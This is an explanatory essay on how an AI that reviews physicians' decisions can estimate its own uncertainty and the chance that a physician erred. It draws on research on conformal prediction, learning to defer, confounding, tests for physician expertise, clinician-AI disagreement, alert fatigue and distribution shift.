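Mathematicians have proved that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a doctor who gives each patient a range, such as 10 to 15 points, for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Known methods can guarantee that 95% of these ranges will be right on average, assuming only that new patients come from the same population as the old ones. But the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else.

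Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for each individual without further assumptions. If a feature such as blood pressure can take any value, the records contain nobody exactly like the new patient, so the data can't rule out that outcomes change abruptly at exactly his values. A method that guaranteed coverage for him anyway would have to give ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

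Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could keep a weaker promise, that its ranges are right for 95% of every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude way is to make the ranges so wide that they are right for 99.5% of all patients. Even if all the failures fell in a single group of 10%, only 5% of that group would get a wrong range. The main theorem is that no method can do substantially better than this crude one.

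Useful guarantees become possible again if they only have to cover certain groups, such as men under 25 or patients within a set distance of each other on some measure of similarity. The collection of groups has to be simple enough for the number of cases available. This is a good reason to name the groups in advance, as multicalibration does.

A related theorem in Barber (2020), *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, is closer to the question of whether a physician is wrong, because it covers yes-or-no outcomes. It concerns intervals that must contain the individual's true probability 95% of the time. Imagine two hospitals. In the first, every decision has a 10% probability of being wrong. In the second, the patient's exact features determine whether the decision is wrong, so the probability is 100% for one patient in ten and 0% for the others, with no visible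 pattern. If no two patients are exactly alike, the records of the two hospitals look the same. An interval that is valid in both has to include 10% for the first hospital, and usually 0% or 100% for the second.

By Barber's formula, the 95% intervals in the first hospital must be at least 75 percentage points long on average, whether there are a thousand cases or a million. But an AI that gives every decision a 10% probability of being wrong is calibrated in both hospitals. So data can support a claim that an AI is calibrated even when they can't establish the probability for one patient.

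The theorem doesn't apply if patients fall into a limited number of exact profiles, as they do with ten yes/no features. The AI can then estimate each profile's risk separately, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the intervals shrink towards zero as cases accumulate. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out what happens in between. With M equally common profiles and n cases, the intervals can shrink only if M is well below n². The shortest possible length is then proportional to

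M^(1/4) / n^(1/2).

Going from 10 features to 20 multiplies the number of profiles by 1,024, but by this formula it takes only 32 times as many cases to get intervals of the same length. The method can work even if most profiles never appear in the data. It starts with a guess about every profile's risk, perhaps from a learned model, and uses the profiles that appear at least twice to measure how far off the guess is. If the guess is poor, the intervals are still valid but longer. With 20 features and 1,000 patients, you would expect less than one matching pair if all profiles were equally common, so there would be almost nothing to check the guess against. Real data probably contain more matching pairs because, as Lee and Barber note, most combinations of features may be extremely rare.

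The other option is to make assumptions. If the AI can assume that risk changes only gradually with age, it can learn something about a man of 58 from men of 57 and 59. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) still treats the impossibility results as basic limits, and mentions a method that assumes a particular form for the prediction errors. Such assumptions may be reasonable for ordinary patients, but they are riskier for someone like the diabetic marathon runner, because there are few similar cases to test them on.

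### Pooling cases from different physicians

As with patients, the AI has to choose how broadly to group physicians. A hierarchical model is a compromise between using only Dr Lee's few cases and treating all physicians as one class. It works like the Beta(1, 19) prior for her error rate, except that the AI uses everyone's cases to learn how much physicians differ, instead of assuming it. The model can also let her accuracy depend on the kind of case.

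Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, applied this idea to learning to defer, so that a system can work with a doctor who is new to it. The doctor first answers a small set of old cases with known answers, for instance as a warm-up before a shift. One part of the system summarises these answers, and the rejector uses the summary and the new case to decide whether to defer. In one version, the system gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new one, so a doctor with a poor overall record can still get the cases she is good at.

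Tailor and colleagues simulated three experts who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and included one group of hard cases on which the model could only guess between two answers. The experts' average accuracy is 59%, which is better than guessing, so a rule based on the average would send these cases even to the expert who is almost always wrong. A system trained on the average expert did send too many cases to the worst expert and too few to the best. The new system used 60 old cases to tell the experts apart. It never deferred to the worst expert and sent all the hard cases to the best one.

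Further tests used 50 old cases per expert for photographs and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. Half of the experts in each test were new to the system. The system's advantage over the average-expert system was largest when the experts had different specialities, and shrank as they became more alike. The experts were all simulated, so 50 to 140 cases may not be enough for real doctors, whose strengths are harder to describe.

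Later work deals with other kinds of scarcity. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) is about systems with many experts who have each labelled only a few cases. Training a separate model for each expert would take a lot of resources and would prevent the system from applying what it learns about one expert to similar ones. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) is about systems in which a few experts are the best choice for most cases. For example, if one radiologist is best for 95% of X-rays, the system has few examples from which to learn who should read the rest.

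Experts may also come and go while the system is learning. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses this problem. In one test, its method chose much more accurate experts than a baseline that picked an available expert at random whenever the model's confidence was below 50%. But each "expert" was a group of human annotators, with noise added so that each group knew only four of the ten kinds of image.

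Pooling can hide an unusually good physician. Suppose most physicians who send home men with a certain kind of chest pain are wrong half the time, but Dr Lee is wrong only 10% of the time. If the AI starts with an estimate of 50% and gives it the weight of 20 cases, then after 10 of her decisions with 1 mistake it will estimate her error rate at (10 + 1)/(20 + 10), or 37%. Even after 100 decisions with 10 mistakes, the estimate is 17%. The AI will question her much more often than it should until it has seen a great many of her cases.

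The AI's assumptions about the population can also hide an unusually bad physician. Suppose Dr Lee makes 5 mistakes in 10 cases. With the Beta(1, 19) prior, in which error rates vary smoothly around an average of 5%, the AI estimates her error rate at 6/30, or 20%. If the AI instead assumes that 99% of physicians have an error rate of 5% and the other 1% have a rate of 50%, the average is almost the same, but her record is about 4,000 times as probable for a physician of the second kind, so the estimate rises to 49%. A hospital with 200 physicians would have only about two of the second kind, so the AI would have very little evidence about which assumption is right.

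## How can a system tell a physician's error from knowledge it does not have?

A system usually can't tell a physician's error from knowledge it lacks by using the records alone. When a decision looks wrong, the physician may have made a mistake, or she may have noticed something that nobody wrote down. More records of the same kind don't help, because they look the same in both cases. The system needs a different kind of evidence, such as the results of similar patients who happened to get a different physician.

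### Why more records don't settle it

A bad outcome can follow a good decision. Suppose 5% of the men Dr Lee sends home should have stayed, and that these men have a 6% risk of a heart attack within a month, while the others have a 1% risk. If one of the men she sends home has a heart attack within the month, the probability that she was wrong to send him home rises from 5% to 24%, but she is still much more likely to have been right. If he stays well, the probability falls only slightly, to 4.8%.

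Nobody can observe what would have happened if he had stayed, so the AI has to compare him with other men who did, and they may have been sicker to begin with. This problem, called confounding, can make a good treatment look harmful if physicians give it mainly to sicker patients. An AI can adjust for it if the records show how sick each patient was, but not if the physician acted on something the records leave out.

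In an invented example, Dr Lee checks whether men with chest pain are clammy, which the hospital doesn't record. An emergency drug helps the clammy men and slightly harms the others. She gives it only to the clammy men, which is the right decision every time.

| | Share of men | Die with the drug | Die without it | Dr Lee's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clammy | 20% | 12% | 20% | Drug |
| Not clammy | 80% | 3% | 2% | No drug |

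In the AI's data, 12% of the men who got the drug died, compared with 2% of those who didn't, and the records show no other difference between the two groups. The AI infers that the drug raises the risk of death by 10 percentage points. In fact, the drug lowers the risk by 8 points for the men who get it.

With records of 1,000 men, the AI's 95% interval for the increase runs from about 5 to 15 points. With 100,000 men, it runs from 9.5 to 10.5. The interval has narrowed around the wrong answer, so the AI will be almost certain that Dr Lee makes a mistake whenever she gives the drug. If the hospital took the AI's advice and stopped using the drug, deaths would rise from 40 to 56 per 1,000 men.

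A randomised trial would remove the confounding, but the AI still couldn't tell which men were clammy. If the drug were assigned at random, 4.8% of the men who got it would die, compared with 5.6% of those who didn't. The AI would correctly conclude that the drug helps on average, but it would then object whenever Dr Lee rightly withheld it from a man who wasn't clammy. If every man got the drug, 48 per 1,000 would die, more than the 40 who die under Dr Lee's decisions.

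Another problem is selective labels, which means that outcomes are known only for the cases where a particular decision was taken. Suppose 1,000 patients look alike in the records. Physicians test the 100 who worry them most and find 20 heart attacks. An AI that learns only from test results will give all 1,000 patients a 20% risk. If 1% of the other 900 are having a heart attack, the AI will flag 900 sensible decisions not to test. Treating all untested patients as healthy would be the opposite mistake, because the AI could never discover that a physician had missed a heart attack.

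### The heart-attack testing study

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2023) is the best-known attempt to get past these problems. Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied how emergency physicians decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model on the hospital records of tested patients to predict, from what was known at the time, whether a test would find something to treat. They then looked for patients whose predicted risk didn't fit the physician's decision, and used their later outcomes to judge whether the physician had made a mistake or had information the model lacked.

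Overtesting is the easier error to check, because tested patients have results. Physicians who test patients the model rates as low-risk may have spotted a warning sign. If so, the tests should find more heart attacks than the model predicts. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that these patients did not benefit from testing, so any extra knowledge the physicians had wasn't helping.

Untested patients have no test results, so the researchers looked at their health afterwards. Suppose the model gives 100 untested patients a 10% risk each. If the physicians had good reasons to think these patients were safe, perhaps one would have a serious heart problem in the following weeks. If about ten do, the physicians probably had no such reasons. In the study, patients with a high predicted risk went untested and then had serious heart problems, and some died.

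That still doesn't show that testing would have helped them. To find out, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts with different testing rates. Staffing limits the number of stress tests, which check the heart while it is working hard, so a patient's chance of getting one depends partly on when they arrive. If the patients are otherwise alike, comparing shifts works somewhat like a randomised trial. The comparison supported the earlier findings.

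Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute much of the problem to errors of judgement, because the same physicians who overtest also miss high-risk patients. Earning money from tests gives a hospital a reason to do too many, but it doesn't explain the missed patients. They suggest that physicians use too simple a picture of risk and pay too much attention to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. In a talk about the work, also called *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer said of the wider problem that up to 90% of tests are wasted, while missed heart attacks remain the top malpractice claim.

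This result calls for caution, since a shift that tests less may also be busier, and its patients may do worse because they get less attention of every kind. The result also depends on what counts as a heart attack. Obermeyer called this "a data question", since a model has to predict some recorded variable, and it isn't obvious which one to use. It could be a blood test for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), a change on the heart tracing, or something else. A model that predicts the wrong variable will flag physicians for missing things they were right to ignore.

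The study also assumes that a test is worth the same for every patient with the same risk, which may be false. A physician might decide not to test a very frail man because he couldn't survive the treatment that a positive result would call for. Although she knows his risk is high, the model will count her decision as a mistake.

### When do decisions prove a mistake?

Rambachan (2022) worked out what a researcher must assume before a pattern of decisions can prove that someone predicts badly, in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. The decision-maker can have any private information and weigh the two kinds of error in any proportion. Rambachan counts her as making systematic mistakes only if no combination of private information and permitted preferences could explain her choices.

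Suppose a physician tests every patient whose risk, given everything she knows, is above some threshold. Then in any group to which that threshold applies, the average risk must be at least the threshold among the patients she tests and at most the threshold among those she doesn't. So if 2% of the patients she tests in one group turn out to be having a heart attack, and at least 5% of those she leaves untested in another group are, she can't be following this rule. Whatever she knew, she would have done better to test fewer patients in the first group and more in the second.

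The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that some of the patients' characteristics affect only their risk, not how much a test is worth to them. Otherwise the physician could have a different threshold for every group, and the comparison between 2% and 5% would not prove an error. The second is that the researcher can put limits on what happened to the untested patients. Without such limits, the physician could somehow have known that none of them was having a heart attack.

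One way to get these limits is to compare physicians whose patients are assigned at random. Imagine that Dr Lee and Dr Patel are each randomly assigned 1,000 patients with diabetes and nausea, and that the test never misses a heart attack. Dr Patel tests 500 of hers and finds 55 heart attacks, so at least 5.5% of such patients are having one. Dr Lee tests 100 and finds 10. Leaving chance aside, her patients must also include at least 55 having a heart attack, so she has missed at least 45 among the 900 she didn't test, or 5%. If Dr Lee also tests 500 patients with chest pain but no diabetes, and only 10 of them (2%) are having a heart attack, her decisions fail the test for error. The calculation doesn't assume that Dr Patel is a better physician, or that the two of them notice the same things. But if diabetes changes how much patients gain from being tested, Dr Lee may have used a different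 threshold for each group without making an error.

Rambachan applied the method to judges in New York City, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The outcome is whether a released defendant fails to appear in court, which nobody can observe for defendants who stay in jail. At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013, even when the method allowed them to treat defendants differently by characteristics such as race. Their mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, whom the judges treated too much alike.

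This suggests that an AI has the strongest case against a human decision at the extremes. When Rambachan simulated an algorithm that took over only those decisions from the judges who made mistakes, the results were never worse than before and were up to 20% better, on a measure that combines missed court dates with the number of people detained. Replacing these judges entirely could be up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight the two received. (Both figures are worst-case estimates, because the outcomes of detained defendants are unknown.)

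The method is demanding because it compares every pair of groups and needs enough cases in each. It also finds mistakes in a pattern of decisions but not in a single decision. In the example, Dr Lee should have tested more of the 900 patients with diabetes and nausea, but the numbers don't show which ones. She may have had a good reason not to test a given patient.

### Testing whether physicians know more than the AI

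You can also ask whether physicians' decisions contain any information that the AI's data lack. Comparing their accuracy with the AI's won't answer this, because a physician who uses the recorded data poorly may be less accurate than the AI and still notice something important that isn't recorded.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for whether a physician's judgement draws on information missing from the recorded data. Let X be the recorded data, Y the outcome and Ŷ the physician's judgement. The test examines the hypothesis that Y and Ŷ are independent given X, which means that the physician's judgement does not help predict the outcome once you know the recorded data.

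The test pairs patients who have the same or nearly the same data. It then randomly swaps the physicians' decisions within each pair, many times, and counts how often the shuffled decisions fit the outcomes as well as the real ones did. If this rarely happens, the physicians were probably using information that isn't in X.

Suppose that in each of 20 pairs of patients, physicians admitted one and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two turned out to need the hospital. Physicians with no extra information would admit the right one in about 10 pairs. If they did so in 16, the probability of doing at least that well by chance would be about 0.6%. Pairs in which both patients got the same decision, or had the same outcome, don't affect the result.

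Alur and colleagues applied this test to decisions about patients who came to the emergency department of a large academic hospital system with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard risk score, based on nine inputs, was arguably better than the physicians at identifying who needed to be in hospital. Even so, they found strong evidence that the physicians' decisions used information the score didn't have. A hospital that replaced the physicians with the score because it was more accurate would lose this information.

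The test can give a false alarm if the paired patients aren't alike enough. If one patient in a pair is slightly older and physicians admit older patients more often, the physicians' decisions may fit the outcomes better than chance because of age, which is already in the data. Using more pairs gives the test more power but usually means accepting worse matches.

If the hypothesis is true, an AI that makes the best possible use of the data can ignore a physician's disagreement, as in the earlier example of the scan. If it is false, disagreement should change the AI's confidence for at least some patients, but the test doesn't measure by how much.

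A later method by Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, comes closer to an answer. It uses human judgement to distinguish between patients an algorithm can't tell apart. For example, suppose an AI gave 400 past patients a 20% risk of a disease, and 80 of them had it. Physicians suspected the disease in 100 of them, of whom 50 had it, and didn't suspect it in the other 300, of whom 30 had it. For the next such patient, the AI should raise its estimate to 50% if the physician suspects the disease and lower it to 10% if she doesn't. Alur and colleagues found that algorithms often did better than people on average, but that human judgement improved the predictions for certain cases, which could be identified in advance.

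This works for a diagnosis, because a physician's opinion doesn't change whether the patient has the disease. It wouldn't help the AI in the drug example. Dr Lee's decision reveals which men are clammy, but all of them get the drug, so the AI never sees how they would do without it.

Even real extra information doesn't change what anyone should do if it leaves the probability of a mistake on the same side of the threshold. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

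### What disagreement should do to the AI's confidence

Many philosophers think that when two equally capable experts look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. This is called the equal-weight view. Suppose an AI is 90% sure that a bone is broken, and an equally reliable physician with the same evidence is 90% sure that it isn't. Under this view, the AI should lower its confidence to 50%.

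Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that an AI is not a peer. Physicians who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree to collect more evidence. An AI can't exchange reasons in this way, they say, because even the methods for explaining its output only help the physician interpret it. She can neither argue with the AI nor simply ignore it, so she has to justify her own diagnosis without getting any reasons in reply. Under their proposed "rule of disagreement", she must get a second opinion from another physician if the AI's diagnosis contradicts hers, but needs to do nothing more if it agrees.

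Kempt and Nagel compare the situation to a physician asking a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, then dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say the physician may not just adopt his diagnosis, since he can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems reasonable, but the disagreement should surely make her less confident in her own diagnosis. Their argument is about who answers for a decision and doesn't address how likely each physician is to be right.

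An AI's track record can help show whether it is right in a specific disagreement. Kempt and Nagel reject a good track record as a general argument that doesn't apply to a specific disagreement, but this is too strict, because the record can cover similar cases. If the AI has disagreed with physicians about 200 similar fractures and been right in 120, then 60% is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that it is right in the next such disagreement, whether or not it can explain itself. (The earlier calculation, in which an AI with 90% accuracy was right in only 61% of its disagreements, estimates the same quantity without such a record.) What the physician says about this fracture can then raise or lower the estimate.

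The other half of the rule is also open to question. In *Agree to disagree*, a 2022 reply, Jongsma and Sand argued that the burden of justification should be the same whether the AI agrees or disagrees with the physician, since both can be wrong together. In the earlier example, the AI and the physician agreed in 850 of 1,000 cases and were both wrong in 50 of those, so about 6% of their agreements were mistakes. For a dangerous condition, that could be enough to justify a second opinion. Agreement should raise the AI's confidence, but by less if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

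Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, go further and doubt that there should be any standard procedure. In their example, an imaginary AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would rather give no treatment and watch the patient closely, and guidelines don't settle which option is better.

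Pozzi and colleagues consider three ways of resolving the disagreement and find all three too simple. Deferring to the AI disregards what Dr Parker has learned from seeing and talking with the patient. Overruling it may waste a useful warning, and official guidelines that let humans overrule an AI seldom specify when they should. A second opinion takes time that a patient with a clot in the lung may not have, and the second physician might recommend a third treatment. Pozzi and colleagues point out that Dr Parker could instead learn from the disagreement and choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither Dr Parker nor the AI had proposed.

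A calculated threshold can easily include the objection about time, because delay adds to the downside of a second opinion. If delay made that downside 5 times as large in the chest pain example, the threshold would rise from about 3% to 14%. The possibility of a third treatment is harder to include, because then the AI and the physician can both be wrong.

Their most useful point for an AI's confidence is that disagreements have different sources, which should have different effects:

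- **Different evidence.** Dr Parker has seen how the patient looks, and the AI has only the scan and the records. The AI's confidence should fall, and it should fall most where physicians' unrecorded observations have proved reliable.
- **Different weighing of the same evidence.** Both know about the old bleeding, but Dr Parker takes it more seriously. How far the AI's confidence should fall depends on who has judged such risks better in the past.
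- **Different values.** The patient is afraid of bleeding and would accept a higher risk from the clot to avoid it. The AI has no reason to change its estimate of either risk, but it should be much less confident that Dr Parker is wrong.

Suppose the full dose lowers the risk of dying from the clot by 1 percentage point and raises the risk of serious bleeding by 3 points. The treatment is worthwhile if a serious bleed is a quarter as bad as death (3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is less than 1), but not if it is half as bad (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). An AI could know both risks exactly and still be unable to tell whether the decision was a mistake, because the answer also depends on how one weighs a bleed against death.

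Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol would be ill-advised. But an AI that watches physicians has to follow some rule about when to speak up, even if the rule is never to do so. A better response to their argument is a rule that has the AI find out what kind of disagreement it is. The AI could ask the physician whether she has seen something that isn't in the record, reads the same findings differently, or is following the patient's wishes. Her answers would give the AI a record of how often each kind of reason turns out to be good. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also describes structured protocols as a promising way to handle a strong model that contradicts the physician.

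The AI should get the physician's opinion before she sees its own. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a summary of their paper, Kempt and Nagel concede that physicians may be tempted to let the machine go first and then fit their diagnosis to its answer. Overruling a machine can also mean extra work. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer, and who then has to document and justify not taking a biopsy. If physicians agree with the AI to avoid this work, and it counts their agreement as independent support, it will become more confident each time one of them abandons a correct decision.

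## What goes wrong when the confidence is miscalibrated?

An AI that is overconfident in its own answers acts when it should ask a human, and an underconfident one asks when it could safely act. If it overestimates how often physicians are wrong, it raises false alarms, and physicians who get many of those may start to ignore the real ones. Some of these errors persist because the AI often learns whether it was right only when it escalates.

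### What a biased AI costs

Suppose a mistake is ten times as bad as having a human review the decision. Then the AI should act alone only if its answer has at least a 90% chance of being right.

| Confidence | Actually right | What the AI does | Average cost | Cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | Acts | 2 | 1 |
| 85% | 97% | Escalates | 1 | 0.3 |

The overconfident AI wastes 1 unit per case and the underconfident one wastes 0.7.

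DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved a general result about such errors. Suppose the AI's confidence is always μ above the real probability *p*. It then escalates when *p* + μ is below the threshold τ, which is the same as escalating when

*p* < τ − μ.

With a threshold of 90%, an AI that is overconfident by 10 points behaves like a calibrated AI with a threshold of 80%. One that is underconfident by 5 points behaves as if the threshold were 95%. The theorem states that the expected cost rises with the size of μ in both directions. (If no cases lie between the intended threshold and the effective one, the bias changes nothing.)

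A small bias does little harm because it only affects cases where acting and asking for a review have nearly the same expected loss. At a real probability of 89%, the expected loss is 1.1 for acting and 1 for a review. A larger bias affects more cases, and the wrong choice does more harm in the added ones. If the real probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, overconfidence of 5 points adds 0.025 to the average loss per case. Doubling the overconfidence quadruples the added loss, so 10 points adds 0.1.

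Overconfidence can also do more damage in the worst case. An overconfident AI can waste 9 units on a single case by acting on an answer that is certainly wrong, while an underconfident AI can waste at most 1 unit per case, because the worst it can do is send every case to a human.

A constant bias is easy to correct once you know about it. If the AI's confidence is always 5 points too high, you can raise the threshold from 90% to 95%. But the bias often varies between kinds of cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's escalations that it estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to its actual 78%. Yet it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of Wikipedia comments. Raising the threshold would make it escalate even more loan applications that it could handle, while lowering the threshold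 would let through even more mistakes about comments.

### Two hundred flags

Suppose an AI flags 200 physician decisions as wrong, with 80% confidence in each flag. If the AI is calibrated, 160 of the flags point to real mistakes and 40 are false alarms. If only 30% of the flags are correct, 60 point to real mistakes and 140 are false alarms.

With the earlier chest pain figures, second opinions are still worthwhile for all 200, because each one costs 1 unit and prevents 0.3 × 0.7 × 50 = 10.5 units of harm on average.

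Letting the AI overrule the physician would be much worse. It would do so at 80% confidence, because the threshold for replacing a decision was 75%. If exactly one of the two is right in each case, the AI would correct 60 mistakes and replace 140 correct decisions with wrong ones. The average loss would be 35 units per case, compared with 15 for leaving the physician's decision alone and 5.5 for getting a second opinion.

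Underconfidence about a physician's mistakes is harder to notice. Suppose the AI assigns each of 200 decisions a 2% probability of error, but 10% of them are wrong. With a threshold of 3%, it flags none of them, and 20 mistakes go uncorrected. Second opinions on all 200 would have cost 200 units and prevented 700 units of harm.

### How clinicians respond to false alarms

Hospitals have used computer alerts about prescriptions for decades, and clinicians dismiss most of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Depending on the study, experts who checked the overrides judged 29% to 100% of them appropriate, for instance because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. But all five studies that looked at harm found that inappropriate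 overrides led to more adverse drug effects.

The override rate depends on the setting as well as on the alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers and patients' genes. Clinicians overrode 4% of the alerts in emergency medicine and 52% of those in family and internal medicine. So a high override rate alone doesn't prove that the alerts are bad or the clinicians are careless.

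False alarms could lead physicians to ignore many correct flags. *Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms* quotes the claim that people answer about 90% of alarms from a system they think is 90% reliable, and about 10% if they think it is 10% reliable. If physicians treated each AI's 200 flags this way, they would follow up 80% of the calibrated AI's flags and look at about 128 of the 160 real mistakes. Once they noticed that only 30% of the overconfident AI's flags were right, they would follow up 30% of them and look at about 18 of the 60 real mistakes. They would do better to follow up all 200, because each call is still worth making, but a physician who has just dealt with several false alarms may not think so.

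Evidence from real alarms broadly supports the worry that unnecessary alerts slow people's responses, though the size of the effect is uncertain. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward required no action. The more alarms requiring no action a patient had set off in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next potentially critical one. But the study was too small to adjust for workload, and nurses might have responded more slowly because they were busy for other reasons.

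Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined whether clinicians stop responding to alerts because they get too many uninformative messages to sort through or because they gradually get used to a familiar one. The records of 112 primary care clinicians favoured the first explanation. The likelihood of accepting any reminder was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit, and it was also lower when more of the reminders were repeats. Clinicians' responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. A hospital with an overconfident AI should therefore probably try to cut useless flags before it tries to make flags more eye-catching.

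Staff can sometimes keep responding quickly to serious alarms even as alarms become more frequent. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found that staff in three Swedish emergency departments typically confirmed a high-severity alarm within 11 seconds. It took 128 more alarms an hour to slow this response by one second, but only about 5 more to slow the response to low-severity alarms by the same amount. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, several experiments found that false alarms made drivers comply less with hazard warnings, but others found similar compliance whatever the false alarm rate.

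The most relevant evidence for AI comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared two systems that both detected every lesion when tested on their own, but had false positive rates of 3.2% and 0.6%. Doctors found precancerous growths in 44.3% of patients without AI, 50.4% with the 0.6% system, and 43.4% with the 3.2% system. The 3.2% system therefore did not help doctors find growths in more patients, even though it had detected every lesion on its own. Doctors using it also more often removed tissue that turned out not to need removal. The systems may have differed in other ways, and the 3.2% system's false alarms tended to stay on the screen longer, so the false positive rate alone may not explain the whole gap.

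### Why the surest flags are often overestimates

A hospital that can provide only a few second opinions will use them on the decisions that look most likely to be wrong. Some of those decisions look that way because the AI has overestimated their chance of being wrong. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for managers who choose the option with the highest estimated value. On average, that option turns out worse than estimated, even if the original estimates are unbiased.

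Suppose ten decisions each have a 30% probability of being wrong. The AI's estimates are right on average, but chance errors give them a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 45%. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's calculations, in which the highest of three estimates is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, and the highest of ten by 1.54. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2 standard deviations for 30 estimates, so the AI's highest estimate would average about 50%.

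The effect is weaker if some decisions really are worse than others. For three decisions with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40%, the average overestimate for the one the AI picks falls from 8.5 points to 5.4, and the AI picks the worst decision 73% of the time. (The original paper gave a much smaller overestimate for this case, equivalent to 2.2 points, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.)

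The same thing happens if the AI flags every decision above a threshold. For example, an AI might face 1,000 decisions, of which 900 have a 20% probability of being wrong and 100 have a 40% probability. Its estimate of that probability is exactly right half the time, 20 percentage points too high a quarter of the time, and 20 points too low a quarter of the time.

| AI's estimate | Decisions with a 20% probability | Decisions with a 40% probability | Average real probability |
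|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 225 | 0 | 20% |
| 20% | 450 | 25 | 21% |
| 40% | 225 | 50 | 24% |
| 60% | 0 | 25 | 40% |

An AI can be unbiased and still badly calibrated. Here, its estimates are right on average for both kinds of decision, but if it flags everything at 40% or above, it overestimates the probability of a mistake for most of the decisions it flags. Of the 275 decisions it estimates at 40%, 225 are ordinary ones for which that estimate is too high.

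Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what was known beforehand, as with the Beta(1, 19) prior. If the prior is right, the expected disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim asks where the prior would come from. A hospital could get one from past reviews, which in this example would show that an estimate of 40% should be about 24%.

This correction can also change which cases come first. Suppose reviewers found mistakes in 3 of 5 past decisions of one kind and in 250 of 500 of another. The raw rates are 60% and 50%, so the first kind seems more urgent. With the earlier prior, the estimates become (1 + 3)/(20 + 5) = 16% and (1 + 250)/(20 + 500) = 48%. Without the correction, the AI will tend to be most confident about the kinds of decisions it has seen least often.

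### When the hospital changes

An AI's confidence can become miscalibrated even if the AI doesn't change, because new cases can differ from the ones it learned from. In hospitals, for example, patients, equipment and guidelines change over time.

Suppose an AI learns to detect bleeding in the brain at a hospital where 20% of scans show it. It assigns an 80% chance of bleeding to a certain kind of scan, which is 16 times as common among patients with bleeding as among those without. The hospital then starts using the AI on a group in which only 2% of patients have bleeding. The odds of bleeding for that kind of scan are now 16:49, or about 25%, but the AI still gives 80%. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes a similar problem reported by radiologists who used a tool for this task. Many saw false positives as a major barrier,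 and the paper notes that even a technically good system can produce a large share of false alerts when the condition is rare.

A shadowing AI can cause this kind of drift when physicians learn from its flags. Suppose it raises 200 flags a year with 80% confidence, and 160 of them identify real mistakes. The physicians then stop making three-quarters of those mistakes. The next year, the AI flags the remaining 40 mistakes and about 40 correct decisions, as it did before. Patients are safer, but only half of the flags are now correct, and the AI still reports 80% confidence.

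New equipment can change what a measurement means. A more sensitive troponin test will detect small amounts of the protein in people who would have tested negative on the old one. An AI trained on results from the old test may treat these new results as signs of a heart attack and flag physicians who correctly send the patients home.

Changes in practice can be worse, because what used to be a mistake can become the right decision. If a new guideline recommends sending certain patients home, an AI trained on older cases will flag the first physicians to follow it. Thousands of old cases may support the flag, so a large reference class doesn't prevent this error.

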